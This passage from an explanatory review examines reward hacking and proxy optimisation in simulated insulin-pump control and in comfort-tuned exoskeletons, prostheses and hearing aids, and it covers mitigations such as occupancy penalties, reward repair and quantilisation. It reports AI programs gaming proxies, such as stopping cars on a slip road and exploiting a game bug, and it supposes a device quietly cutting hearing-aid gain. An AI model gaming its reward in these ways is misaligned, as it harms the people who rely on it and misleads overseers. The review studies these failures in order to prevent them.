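Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: the insulin pump, motorway traffic, lockdown policy in an epidemic, and a video game about flying a plane along a river. They sort the flaws into three types. A *misweighted* proxy includes the right factors but gives them the wrong weights, such as a glucose score that barely counts dangerous lows. An *ontological* misspecification uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time. They class the insulin proxy as this type. A proxy with the wrong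 *scope* measures the right thing over too narrow a range, such as a clotting test at fixed hours.

They then trained programs of different sizes on each proxy. With five of the nine proxies, larger programs earned less true reward. The fall was sudden in four of these cases, while in the fifth, the insulin task, true reward declined without a sudden drop. In one traffic task, a program controls a few cars that have to merge onto a motorway, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller programs merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Programs above a certain size stopped their own cars on the slip road, which kept the motorway fast but left the passengers in those cars stuck.

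Besides making programs larger, Pan and colleagues tried to make them more capable through longer training, better information and finer control. When they let the traffic program adjust its acceleration in smaller steps, the proxy stayed roughly the same but the true reward fell. An engineer watching only the proxy would have missed the drop. If a software update gives a pump a larger network or smaller dose steps, the manufacturer therefore can't rely on a trial of the old version to show that the old proxy is still safe.

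The other four proxies did no harm as the programs grew. In the river game, one proxy rewarded the program for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger programs flew better, survived longer and so collected more points, which were the true reward. Some programs, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. Another proxy for the same game, which gave too little weight to smooth flying, did no harm as programs grew, but it lowered the true reward when one program trained on it for long enough.

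### The rise and fall of the true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as a language model is optimised against a proxy. Collecting enough human judgements to trace the whole curve would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, the gold model, in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

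The gold score rose and then fell as the language model moved further from its starting policy. This distance was measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions; *d* is its square root. When the program generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the best proxy score, the gold score follows *d*(α − β*d*), where α describes how quickly it improves at first and β how quickly the improvement erodes. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, or when the program keeps the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a slightly different curve that also rose and then fell.

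Independent bell-curve noise can't explain the fall, because it would only have slowed the gains, as it did for the stimulator with noisy ratings. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors had a different form or another kind of Goodhart failure occurred.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that nearly the same formula also fits programs that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues got better gold scores and less overoptimisation with more comparisons, but, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, they found no clear law for the size of the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did little better than chance. A patient who compared two nights once a day would need about five and a half years to supply that many. A reward model for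 a machine with one dial has far less to learn than one for written answers, so the number doesn't apply directly, but it suggests why a device with many controls might struggle to learn a reward from one wearer.

Gao and colleagues' findings on capability differ from Pan and colleagues' but don't strictly conflict with them. Gao and colleagues compared two language models, one five times the size of the other. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it started from a better position, but it did not overoptimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the start. They compared models that had moved equally far from the start, whereas Pan and colleagues compared programs after training, however far each had moved, and some of their larger programs had found strategies that the smaller ones never reached. Gao and colleagues also tested only two sizes, so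 their result is weak evidence about larger differences in size.

Gao and colleagues also tested the usual safeguard for language models, a penalty on KL divergence from the starting policy. It had the same effect as stopping early. At any given distance from that policy, the penalised program had no better gold score than an unpenalised one, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the details of their training.

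### Penalising the situations a program reaches

*Correlated Proxies* looks for a better penalty and tests it on the insulin pump. Its definition of reward hacking requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. That correlation, *r*, covers only the situations and doses that the reference policy produces, weighted by how often they occur. A proxy can therefore count as good even if it is badly wrong about a glucose level that the reference policy almost never allows, and an optimiser is likely to end up at such a level.

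The reference policy that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe for the insulin task is a program trained to imitate a few runs of a conventional controller. Such a controller is mediocre but safe, and sets the dose based on the size of the glucose error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing.

Penalising unusual doses, much as engineers penalise unusual words in a chatbot, fails to keep a program close to this policy in the insulin task, because small differences add up. Suppose a program trims each dose by an amount that raises glucose by 0.02 millimoles per litre every five minutes. No single dose looks odd, but if nothing offsets the change, glucose is almost 6 millimoles per litre higher after a day, which takes most people from a normal level to a diabetic one. *Correlated Proxies* proves that almost no penalty based on actions alone can guarantee a limit to the harm.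 Its method therefore penalises differences in the *occupancy measure*, which is the share of time that a policy spends in each situation, or in each combination of situation and action.

It also replaces KL divergence with *chi-squared divergence*, which is the new policy's share of time in each situation divided by the reference policy's share, minus 1, averaged over the new policy's time. If the new policy spends 10% of its time at dangerously high glucose and the reference policy spends 1%, the chi-squared divergence is about 0.82 and the KL divergence about 0.14. If the reference policy spends only 0.01% of its time there, the KL divergence rises about fourfold, to 0.60, and the chi-squared divergence about 120-fold, to 99.8. The chi-squared penalty is much larger for a program that spends its time in situations the reference policy almost never reaches, where nobody has checked the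 proxy.

With this penalty, the paper's formula gives a guaranteed minimum for the true reward. If each reward is measured in units of its standard deviation under the reference policy, the true reward improves by at least (Δ − √((1 − *r*²)χ²))/*r*, where Δ is the gain in the proxy, *r* is the correlation between the two rewards, and χ² is the divergence. In the milder example above, *r* is 0.8 and the subtracted term is about 0.54, so if the proxy improves by 0.8, the true reward must improve by at least 0.32. In the harsher example, the proxy would have to improve by about 6 before the formula guaranteed any benefit.

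### Preparing for the worst plausible goal

That guarantee relies on a single penalty for all the ways the proxy might be wrong. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every possible true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their method finds the reward on which a policy would score worst, then adjusts the policy to improve that score. The worst reward has an exact formula, so the program doesn't have to search for it.

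The resulting objective is similar to the earlier one, but it subtracts the square of the proxy gain from the divergence before applying the penalty, so it penalises movement less when that movement raises the proxy. In the mild example, this increases the guaranteed improvement from 0.32 to 0.39.

The table gives the true reward in the insulin task, in thousands. Numbers closer to zero mean less risk to the patient's health.

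| Program | *Correlated Proxies* | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −79.7 |
| Trained on cost, no penalty | −599.0 | not given |
| Trained on cost, chi-squared penalty on doses only | −74.8 | not given |
| Trained on cost, chi-squared penalty on situations and doses | −47.6 | −49.7 |
| Trained for the worst plausible goal | not tested | −48.2 |
| Trained directly on health | −43.4 | not given |

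Without a penalty, the program that minimised cost put the patient at more than eight times the risk they faced under the reference policy. Penalising unusual doses removed most of this harm but did not improve on the reference policy. Penalising unusual situations as well closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and the program trained directly on health. A KL penalty on the same occupancy measure scored −48.9, almost as good as the chi-squared penalty, so most of that gain came from including situations in the penalty.

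These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice. The researchers tried several strengths for each penalty and reported the best, which they could identify only because they had the true reward. A manufacturer would have to choose the strength without it.

Planning for the worst case made little difference to the patient's actual risk, but it greatly improved the score on the method's own test, which rates each program on the least favourable true reward that fits an assumed correlation of 0.9. The worst-case method scored −1.71 standard deviations, and the earlier method scored −255. Both methods did worse than the reference policy, which scores 0 by construction. A perfect solution would score at least 0, because copying the reference policy is always an option.

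The program's performance depended heavily on the assumed correlation. Liu and colleagues trained it with nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. At 0.7 and above it beat the reference policy, with a best score of −33.3 at 0.8. At 0.6 and below it did worse than the reference policy, and at 0.1 its score was −169.3, about twice the reference policy's risk. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low values to excessive caution, but a very cautious program should stay close to the reference policy, so its risk should not double. A more likely cause is an approximation in the training. The method uses a neural network to estimate how unusual each situation is, and in the insulin task that network never flagged a situation as new to the reference policy. Liu and colleagues suspect that it may be missing rare events.

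### Repairing the reward

A penalty leaves the flawed proxy in place, so it can help only to the extent that the reference policy is worth staying close to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to fix the proxy. Their method first trains a program on the original reward. It then collects judgements of which run is better in pairs of runs from this program and the reference policy. It uses these judgements to learn a correction to add to the reward, trains a new program on the corrected reward, and repeats the cycle.

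Suppose the proxy scores a run by the program higher than a run by the reference policy, but a judge says the reference run was better for the patient. The method could correct the reward by raising the reference run's score or lowering the program run's score. It favours lowering, because if it mostly raised scores, the next program would tend to copy the reference policy and might never try anything better. When the proxy and the judge already agree, the method barely changes the reward.

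For the insulin task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report the results only in graphs, on a scale where the reference policy is 0 and a program trained directly on health is 1. A program trained on the repaired reward beat the reference policy and came close to the program trained on health. It also beat the rival methods, which included a penalty on unusual situations with its strength chosen using the true reward. However, when the researchers trained a new program on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repairs, its performance eventually deteriorated. The repair had corrected the errors that a moderately trained program could exploit, but longer training probably exposed others.

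A computer simulated the human feedback in this experiment by comparing runs using the true reward, with some randomness to imitate human inconsistency. Each round compared each of 39 runs from one policy with each of 39 from the other, for a total of 1,521 comparisons. Each comparison covered almost a week of glucose readings and doses. At two minutes per comparison, a diabetes specialist would need about 51 hours for one round. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting so many expert judgements would have been too expensive.

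Inconsistent judges would make this harder. In a much simpler test, where a robot waters tomatoes on a grid, the method tolerated slightly noisier answers but did worse when the noise doubled. Doubling the noise means that a comparison the judge would have got right 90% of the time is right only 75% of the time.

The method depended less on the quality of its reference policy. It did about as well when that policy was a randomly initialised network, which would treat patients badly but still gave the judge something to compare. Reward repair can therefore work without a good reference policy, but it needs a large number of sound judgements.

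### Choosing at random from the better options

*Quantilisation*, which Taylor proposed in 2016, limits harm without an estimate of how well the proxy tracks the goal. The program ranks the options in a trusted distribution by proxy score and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%, instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

Suppose a clinic trusts the range of programmes that its specialists would choose for an implant. A programme drawn at random from this range causes an average of 0.02 serious complications a year that no sensor detects. In the worst case, all of these complications come from the programmes in the top 10% by comfort rating. Those programmes then cause an average of 0.2 a year, because a tenth of the range accounts for all the complications. Choosing at random from the top 10% can therefore raise the expected rate of undetected complications at most tenfold, and choosing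 from the top 1% at most a hundredfold, however misleading the ratings are.

The argument works only if the hidden cost can't be negative, since otherwise good and bad outcomes in the trusted distribution could cancel out and make its average look harmless. It also needs a distribution whose hidden cost is already low, because multiplying a risk by ten may be acceptable when the risk is small but probably isn't when it is moderate.

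The limit somewhat reduces the benefit. In the earlier example with 100 noisy stimulator settings, choosing at random among the ten best-rated settings gives about 70% of the expected benefit of the top-rated one. Keeping the best of ten random draws from the trusted distribution has the same tenfold limit, because the chosen option can't cause more complications than all ten together.

A quantiliser's protection weakens quickly over repeated choices. If an insulin pump applied the 10% rule separately to each dose, some sequences of two doses could become a hundred times as likely as under the trusted policy, and the pump chooses 288 doses a day. To avoid this, a designer would have to apply the rule once, to a complete dosing policy, and would need a trusted distribution of such policies to draw from. None of the insulin experiments tested a quantiliser, so the argument for using one relies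 on arithmetic.

### What the simulated patient leaves out

The score of −599.0 shows how much harm a bad proxy can do, but it is weak evidence of how often proxies fail. Researchers keep using the insulin task because its proxy fails. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shortened the training to save time, they checked that optimising the proxy still led to reward hacking. Five of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies failed, but that rate doesn't apply to medical devices because the researchers designed all nine to be flawed.

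The "true" reward in these experiments is also a formula based on glucose. In a clinical trial it would be a surrogate endpoint for outcomes such as blindness, kidney failure and death. The experiments show that a program can score well on one formula and badly on another, but a program that did well on the "true" reward could still fail a real patient in ways the formula omits. The size of the harm is also uncertain, because an unpenalised program drives glucose to extremes, where the simulator is probably based on the least human data.

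More importantly for devices that rely on reported comfort, the simulated patient never reports anything. It can't get used to a symptom, misremember a bad night, skip a meal because it distrusts the pump, or give a high score to please a nurse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists three causes of reward hacking in language models: reducing complex aims to a simple score, searching hard for high scores, and the program and its evaluator adapting to each other. The insulin task includes the first two, but its evaluator is a fixed formula, so the task can't show what happens when the patient adapts to the device.

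The remedies also depend on information that a manufacturer may not have. The penalties need a reference policy that is safe and reasonably good, reward repair needs thousands of reliable judgements, and the worst-case method needs a value for the correlation. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating it from a sample of cases with measurements of both the proxy and the true reward. With 30 independent cases and an observed correlation of 0.8, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.90. The paper suggests using the lower end for extra caution, but in its own insulin results an assumed value of 0.6 left the patient worse off than the reference policy. Readings taken five minutes apart from the same patient are far from independent, so collecting 30 independent cases could take many patients or many weeks.

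## Tests on wearers: exoskeletons, prostheses and hearing aids

Unlike simulated patients, people wearing a motorised leg brace or a hearing aid can say how comfortable it is. These devices also suit experiments because many of their effects appear within minutes. Researchers can measure how much energy wearers use when walking, or how well they follow speech, and compare the result with the wearers' preferences. However, most of the walking experiments were very small, and nearly all their participants were healthy.

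### How a device tunes itself to its wearer

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that adds a push at the hip, knee or ankle during each step. The best timing and strength of the push vary from person to person, so engineers often tune the device by *human-in-the-loop optimisation*, trying settings on the wearer and using the measured response to choose the next ones.

In each cycle, the program applies a setting, the wearer walks with it for a few minutes, and the setting receives a score. The program then updates its estimate of which settings are good and chooses the next one. An evolutionary method tries a batch of settings, keeps the best few and draws the next batch from around them. *Bayesian optimisation* keeps a running prediction of the score for every possible setting, with a margin of uncertainty, and picks settings that look promising or have hardly been tried.

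The score usually measures either the energy the wearer uses to walk or the wearer's preference. Researchers calculate energy use from the oxygen and carbon dioxide in the wearer's breath. Wearers express their preference by rating comfort or choosing between two settings.

Energy use is also an estimate, though it looks more objective. It takes several minutes to settle after a change of setting, so researchers usually fit a curve to the first two minutes and extrapolate. Welker, Voloshina and colleagues (2021), in *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, checked this shortcut with one participant who walked for ten minutes on each setting. The setting with the lowest two-minute estimate also had the lowest average over the last two minutes in only half of the batches.

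### When preference and energy cost disagree

Young, Foss and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans*, tested whether people prefer the settings that save them energy. Ten healthy young adults walked on a treadmill in an exoskeleton with air-driven pistons at the hip. The pistons helped with either flexion, which swings the leg forward, or extension, which drives it back, at one of four timings for each. Participants walked for ten minutes in each of these eight conditions and in a ninth with the power off, all in random order. They indicated by a nod whether they preferred each condition to the one before.

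The best timing for extension reduced energy use by 8.4% on average, compared with wearing the exoskeleton unpowered, and the best timing for flexion reduced it by 6.1%. The participants' preferences had no detectable relation to energy use (p = 0.752, where researchers usually look for a value below 0.05). Nine of the ten preferred help with flexion, but six of the ten used the least energy with an extension setting, so at least five people preferred the kind of help that was less efficient for them.

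Participants tended to prefer having the power on, which usually saved energy. They could apparently tell help from no help, but their choices did not indicate the best timing. The study is also too small to rule out a weak relationship. Even if all 80 comparisons (eight per participant) were independent, a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.2 more than half the time. No program was tuning the exoskeleton, so the results show that the two targets can favour different settings, but not how far they would diverge if a program did the tuning.

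Welker and colleagues used programs to tune a laboratory prosthesis for five people who had lost a leg below the knee. Motors beside a treadmill drove the prosthesis's ankle as the participants walked. In one experiment, a program adjusted the ankle's stiffness and the timing of its push to suit a single participant's preference. He tried the settings in batches of five, repeating them over 11 walks of 23 seconds each so that the program could compare them all. He said whether each setting was better or worse than the one before.

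Afterwards he compared the tuned setting with a generic one and with the program's starting setting, in any order he chose. He ranked the starting setting first, calling it "just right", and the tuned setting last, calling it "too passive".

The program failed to achieve the comfort it was tuning for, so this is probably not a case of raising comfort at the expense of health. Perhaps 23 seconds is too short to judge an ankle setting, or the participant's answers were too inconsistent for the program to learn from. A random ranking of three settings would also put the tuned one last a third of the time, so one participant's ranking is weak evidence about the method.

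In a less formal test in the same series, two participants told an experimenter what they liked while he or she adjusted the prosthesis as they walked. With the settings they chose, they used 14% and 6% more energy than with a generic setting, and more than in any other condition in the comparison. Neither knew which setting he was using when he later gave his opinion. One said that his own choice was comfortable from the start but "didn't feel good later". The other complained that his had "definitely not enough push-off". Their preferences during the adjustment were therefore a poor guide to both their energy use and their later preferences.

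Tuning to reduce energy use did no better. Wearers used less energy with the tuned setting than with the generic one in three of eight runs, by at most 3.5%, and more in the other five, by up to 9.1%. Measurement error is about 2% to 3%, so the savings may not be real. In an earlier study, the same approach reduced the energy used to walk with an ankle exoskeleton by an average of 24%. Welker and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people with an amputation can't feel the prosthetic ankle directly, may need longer to learn a new device, and may care more about stability and a comfortable socket than about saving energy.

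### The case for preference as the target

A program that minimises a wearer's energy use is itself optimising a flawed proxy if stability matters more to the wearer. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that comfort, balance, fatigue and exertion all shape a wearer's experience, and that no single physiological measure covers them all. A wearer's preference can, in principle, reflect all four.

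Energy use can even be an almost meaningless measure. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) worked with Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints that walks for people with limited use of their legs. They recorded participants' energy use but found that it did not indicate their preferences, because the wearer doesn't have to make any effort to walk.

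Their program, CoSpar, asks the wearer to compare each walking pattern with the previous one, because people compare two experiences more reliably than they score them. It assumes that each pattern has a hidden value to the wearer, *f*, and that every impression includes a random error with standard deviation σ. The probability that the wearer prefers pattern A to pattern B is then Φ((*f*A − *f*B)/(√2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The wearer chooses A 76% of the time if it is better by σ, but only 56% of the time if it is better by a fifth of σ, so the program needs many comparisons to detect a small difference.

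Three able-bodied people tested CoSpar on one setting, step length, with 15 options between 8 and 18 centimetres. Each completed 20 trials and could also ask for longer or shorter steps. They then ranked three step lengths without knowing which CoSpar rated best, middling and worst. All three rankings matched CoSpar's. Random rankings would all match in only one of 216 experiments on average, so this is good evidence that CoSpar can find what a wearer likes when it adjusts one setting.

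Tucker and colleagues' final ranking recorded preference again, and their energy measurements were uninformative, so neither is evidence that the preferred step is good for the wearer. Such evidence requires a *held-out measure*, which researchers use to judge the device but never to tune it.

Liu, Li and colleagues did have a usable held-out measure. Five healthy adults, all familiar with the device, wore a portable hip exoskeleton with six adjustable parameters. A program learned from 20 choices between pairs of settings, and a session took about 21 minutes. When the participants later compared the tuned setting with random ones, they chose the tuned setting 90.7% of the time. Random settings are a weak comparison, though, and participants chose the random setting more often when it resembled the tuned one.

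The researchers then measured energy use in two or three of the participants. With the preferred settings, it was 14.5% to 15.4% lower than with the exoskeleton switched off, depending on walking speed, and 8.6% to 13.0% lower than without the exoskeleton. In two people, random settings produced 19% to 23% more muscle activity than the preferred ones.

In this experiment, tuning for preference also reduced effort. This is consistent with Young and colleagues, whose participants also tended to prefer useful help to none. Liu, Li and colleagues didn't compare the preferred settings with settings tuned to minimise energy use, so their participants may have given up a further reduction in effort for comfort. With so few participants, it is also hard to say whether the reduction would hold for most wearers.

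### Tuning for two aims at once

A designer who doesn't want to choose between comfort and energy use can look for a *Pareto front*, the set of settings where neither aim can improve without worsening the other. Suppose setting A has a comfort rating of 4 and saves 2% of the wearer's energy, setting B has a rating of 3 and saves 8%, and setting C has a rating of 2 and saves 6%. A and B are on the front because switching between them improves one aim and worsens the other. C is not on it because B is more comfortable and saves more energy.

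Janwani, Lerner and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*, searched for this front in three healthy people. Their exoskeleton estimates the wearer's own turning force at the hip and adds up to 30% of it. The program could adjust the delay of this help and its strength in each direction. Each participant tried 24 settings for three minutes each, wearing a mask that measured energy use and rating their comfort from 1 to 5 on a tablet every minute. In pilot tests, people had often changed their minds about comfort during a trial, so the program could use up to three ratings per setting.

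Before most trials, the program drew a random pair of weights for comfort and energy, then chose the setting with the largest expected improvement under those weights. Because the weights kept changing, it explored many compromises over the session.

One participant was most comfortable with the exoskeleton switched off but most efficient with flexion assistance near its maximum. A program that maximised only this person's comfort would learn to turn the device off. A second participant was most comfortable with weak assistance. The third found strong assistance both comfortable and efficient, so the two goals hardly conflicted.

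Only the third participant had worn the device before. Janwani and colleagues suggest that experience may shift the front. If so, a newcomer's comfort would be a worse guide than an experienced wearer's. One experienced participant isn't enough to establish this, since people also differ in build and in how they walk.

The participants then walked for five minutes on each of six settings, three from the front and three that the program had predicted would be bad for both aims. The front settings did better overall for everyone, but they were compared only with settings chosen to be bad. A harder test was to predict the order of the three front settings on each measure, and the program got 17 of 18 pairs right. The 18 predictions were not independent, because on a Pareto front the more comfortable of two settings must also be the less efficient. In the pair the program got wrong, one setting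 was better on both measures.

Janwani and colleagues also compared their Bayesian method in simulations with an evolutionary one from an earlier exoskeleton study. The evolutionary method approached the true front more slowly when measurements were noisy, because it couldn't distinguish a good setting from one that had scored well once by luck. This is the regressional failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. The Bayesian method reduced it by testing similar settings repeatedly.

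With a Pareto front, the wearer or a clinician chooses the final compromise, but the front accounts only for aims that someone has measured. A setting on the front could still make the device rub the skin or make a fall more likely.

Lakmazaheri, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy*, fixed the compromise in advance. They had a good reason to combine two aims. When an earlier program tuned an ankle exoskeleton for speed alone in younger adults, its effect on energy use ranged from a 31% reduction to a 78% increase compared with normal walking. For ten adults with an average age of 72, Lakmazaheri and colleagues instead minimised this formula:

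cost = (*T*/*T*₀)² + (*E*/*E*₀)²

*T* is the time the wearer takes to cover a fixed distance, and *E* is the rate at which walking uses energy, above the resting rate. *T*₀ and *E*₀ are the same person's values in normal shoes. The researchers gave the two terms equal weight because nobody knows how much older people value speed compared with saving energy, and they expected older people to want a balanced improvement.

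Lakmazaheri and colleagues squared the terms so that a large gain in one would not make up for a loss in the other. Normal walking scores 2, and lower is better. A person who takes 20% longer and uses energy 20% more slowly scores 1.44 + 0.64 = 2.08, which is worse than normal walking. But a person who takes 10% longer and uses energy 30% more slowly scores 1.21 + 0.49 = 1.70, which counts as an improvement. Squaring therefore discourages lopsided results without preventing them. Walking slowly also reduces the rate of energy use, so a program could in principle lower the score just by slowing someone down.

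This didn't happen to most participants. After trying 96 settings over four sessions, participants walked 8% faster on average and used energy at a 19% lower rate than when the exoskeleton applied no force. Eight of the ten improved on both measures. Compared with normal shoes, the gains were about 4% in speed and 13% in energy, and neither was statistically significant. It is unclear how much the personal tuning contributed, because the average tuned setting was close to a generic one from earlier research, and the final session didn't test the generic setting.

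Comfort was not in the formula, but it limited which settings could be used. The exoskeleton could push no harder than each participant would tolerate, and participants could skip any setting they found uncomfortable. A limit like this is less vulnerable to Goodhart's law than a comfort score that a program tries to raise, because the formula gives no credit for comfort beyond what the limit requires.

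The participants were still learning when the study ended. At first, the rhythm of their steps was 95% more variable than in normal walking, and after about four hours it was still 42% more variable. If the researchers' fitted curve held, reducing the excess to 5% would take about 13 hours of walking. A program that stops after one session may therefore find the best setting for a beginner, and the wearer may soon need a different one.

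### Why hearing-aid users often get less sound than prescribed

Hearing aids have had larger trials than exoskeletons. Speech understanding can also serve as a held-out measure, because audiologists can test it separately from how pleasant the sound is. Since 2022, adults in the United States with mild to moderate hearing loss have been able to buy hearing aids over the counter and fit them without a professional. Many fit them with a phone app that lets them adjust the sound or tests their hearing.

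The main setting on a hearing aid is its *gain*, which is how much it amplifies each pitch, in decibels. An extra 10 decibels means ten times the sound power, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. Audiologists commonly set gain targets with a formula called NAL-NL2, which uses hearing test results and is designed to make speech as intelligible as possible while keeping it comfortable. They can check the gain with a tiny microphone in the ear canal.

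Knoetze, Manchaiah and colleagues (2025), in *Gain Analysis of Self-Fitting Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids*, made such measurements in 43 adults who had fitted themselves with two of six devices. The gain was usually below the target. For five of the six devices, the average shortfall for speech at normal volume was under 10 decibels. The usual clinical tolerance is 5 decibels. The match was much worse at high pitches, which carry many of the consonants. At 250 hertz, 76% of measurements were within 5 decibels of the target, compared with 17% at 4,000 hertz.

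Wearers' preferences can't explain the whole shortfall, because some self-fitting devices set the gain automatically from a hearing test. The researchers also used the formula's default targets, without adjusting them for each wearer's experience. Still, other studies suggest that comfort contributes. Knoetze and colleagues describe one in which new users rated a reduced gain as more comfortable than the full prescription, and their preferences stayed the same for six weeks.

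A common explanation is *acclimatisation*, in which people used to years of quiet find normal amplification too loud at first and gradually come to accept it. If so, an app that learned only from the first week's ratings might settle permanently on too little gain.

Knoetze and colleagues followed 15 new users for about a year and found no significant change in gain. Either the users had not come to want more sound, or they had but never went back to the settings. The study didn't record what adjustments they made, so it can't show which explanation is right. Three of the 15 left within three months because they noticed too little benefit. Knoetze and colleagues suggest that devices could raise the gain gradually, guided by the user's feedback. Such a program would have to treat the user's current comfort as a limit on how fast the gain rises, not as the final goal.

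### How reliable are preferences for small changes?

A program that learns from preferences also needs the wearer to notice what it has changed. Whitmer, Caswell-Midwinter and Naylor (2021), in *The effect of stimulus duration on preferences for gain adjustments*, played pairs of clips from a Sherlock Holmes story to 29 adults with experience of hearing aids. The first clip had the listener's usual gain. In the second, the researchers raised or lowered the low, middle or high pitches by 6 or 12 decibels, or changed nothing. The listeners heard each combination ten times and judged each time whether the second clip was better, worse or no different.

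Most adjustments had to be several decibels before listeners expressed a preference more often than not. For cuts to high pitches, the average threshold was about 12 decibels. Whitmer and colleagues counted a listener's judgement of an adjustment as reliable if at least seven of the ten answers were the same. The typical listener was reliable for 67% of adjustments with two-second clips and 75% with four-second clips. Six-second clips brought no further improvement. When the two clips had identical settings, listeners still called the second one better or worse 16% of the time.

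An app that compares settings 2 or 3 decibels apart would therefore collect many unreliable answers. More worryingly, a program with another goal that favoured reducing the high pitches, such as saving battery power, could probably reduce them in small steps without the wearer objecting to any one step.

Wearers' preferences also depend on what they are asked. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification* (Tasnim, Ni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 20 people compared a manufacturer's setting with one that had less gain around 1,000 hertz. They liked the two equally overall, but preferred the manufacturer's setting when asked about understanding speech and the reduced gain when asked about comfort. A program that asked only about comfort would move them away from the setting they thought better for conversation.

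Programs that learn from such comparisons have had mixed but mostly harmless results. In another study in the review, 20 people used a program called SoundSense Learn to adjust their hearing aids in 12 sound scenes. Their ratings of audio quality improved significantly, but their ratings of speech clarity did not. In two further studies of ten people each, participants preferred the settings a program had learned for them to the standard ones, and tests found no loss in word recognition in noise.

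### Do self-fitted users understand speech less well?

Using less gain than prescribed would matter most if it made conversation harder to follow, but the trials show little sign of this. Itatani and Zavaglia (2026), in *Over-the-counter hearing aids and integrated health-monitoring sensors*, review a month-long field trial of 75 people by Sabin and colleagues. Participants who set their own hearing aids with two adjustment wheels did as well as those fitted by an audiologist, both in reported benefit and in tests of speech in noise.

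The self-fitted users in that trial chose gains within 1.8 decibels of the audiologists' overall, and within 5.6 decibels in each frequency band. The result is reassuring about letting people choose, but because the users stayed so close to professional practice, it can't show what happens when comfort leads someone to a setting 10 decibels too low. The study had ties to the manufacturer Bose.

A trial by Zheng and colleagues, also in the review, is a better test because professionals set significantly more gain at 2,000 hertz than self-fitting users chose for themselves. Yet among the 64 people who finished the trial, the two groups had similar results for speech in noise and reported similar benefit. This supports Knoetze and colleagues' suggestion that the prescribed targets may be higher than many people need. A target is a proxy for understanding speech, so a patient whose hearing aid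 doesn't match it may still do well.

The largest trial, by Humes and colleagues, assigned 584 adults to fitting by an audiologist or to one of two self-fitting methods, all with the same hearing aids. After six months, reported benefit with either self-fitting method was no worse than with an audiologist, within the margin the researchers had set. De Sousa and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of an Over-the-Counter Self-fitting Hearing Aid*, found that self-fitting users had a small advantage on two of four measures after two weeks. There were no meaningful differences at six weeks, but both groups had received support and fine-tuning by then, so the trial didn't test self-fitting entirely without help.

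By contrast, in a trial of 245 people, Wu and colleagues found that those who received full audiologist fitting reported more benefit than two over-the-counter groups, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. The over-the-counter groups still averaged close to 4 out of 5. Those groups used prescription hearing aids under simulated over-the-counter conditions, which may have affected the comparison.

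Albazee, Alismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Fitting Versus Professional-Fitting Hearing Aids*, combined the results of seven randomised trials with 1,092 participants, including most of the trials above. The average difference in reported benefit was 0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.44 to 0.46). For speech in noise, it was 0.11 (−0.25 to 0.47). Both averages are close to zero, but the intervals include a moderate advantage for either approach. Results also varied considerably between trials. Albazee and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low and warn against treating it as proof that self-fitting and professional fitting are equivalent.

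A wearer can also be happy with a device that has done little for their hearing, and a company that judges its product by usability scores alone can miss this. Itatani and Zavaglia describe a study by Kruger and colleagues of 25 adults who used Apple's AirPods Pro 2 as hearing aids. The participants rated their usability at 6.7 out of 7, but the AirPods didn't significantly improve their understanding of speech in noise.

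### What small, short studies can detect

Comfort and function diverged most clearly in the walking devices, where people often preferred settings that made them use more energy. Hearing-aid users who chose their own sound mostly ended up with less amplification than the formula prescribes, but without a measurable loss of understanding. Even in the walking devices, the loss was one of efficiency, and none of these studies showed that tuning for comfort had injured anyone.

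These studies would have been unlikely to detect an injury that was uncommon or slow to develop. If a comfort-tuned setting harmed one wearer in ten, a study of three people would have a 73% chance of including nobody it harmed, and a study of ten would have a 35% chance. A trial of 75 would almost certainly include someone it harmed, but the researchers would detect the harm only if it appeared within the month and they were measuring the right thing. Welker and colleagues note that an uneven walk makes the joints of the remaining leg wear out faster in people with a prosthesis. That wear takes far longer to develop than an afternoon treadmill session lasts.

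The programs also had little opportunity to go wrong, because they tried only about 20 to 100 settings, within ranges engineers had already judged safe, and then stopped. A commercial device that adjusted itself every day for years would apply far more optimisation pressure, and its users would often be frailer than the volunteers.

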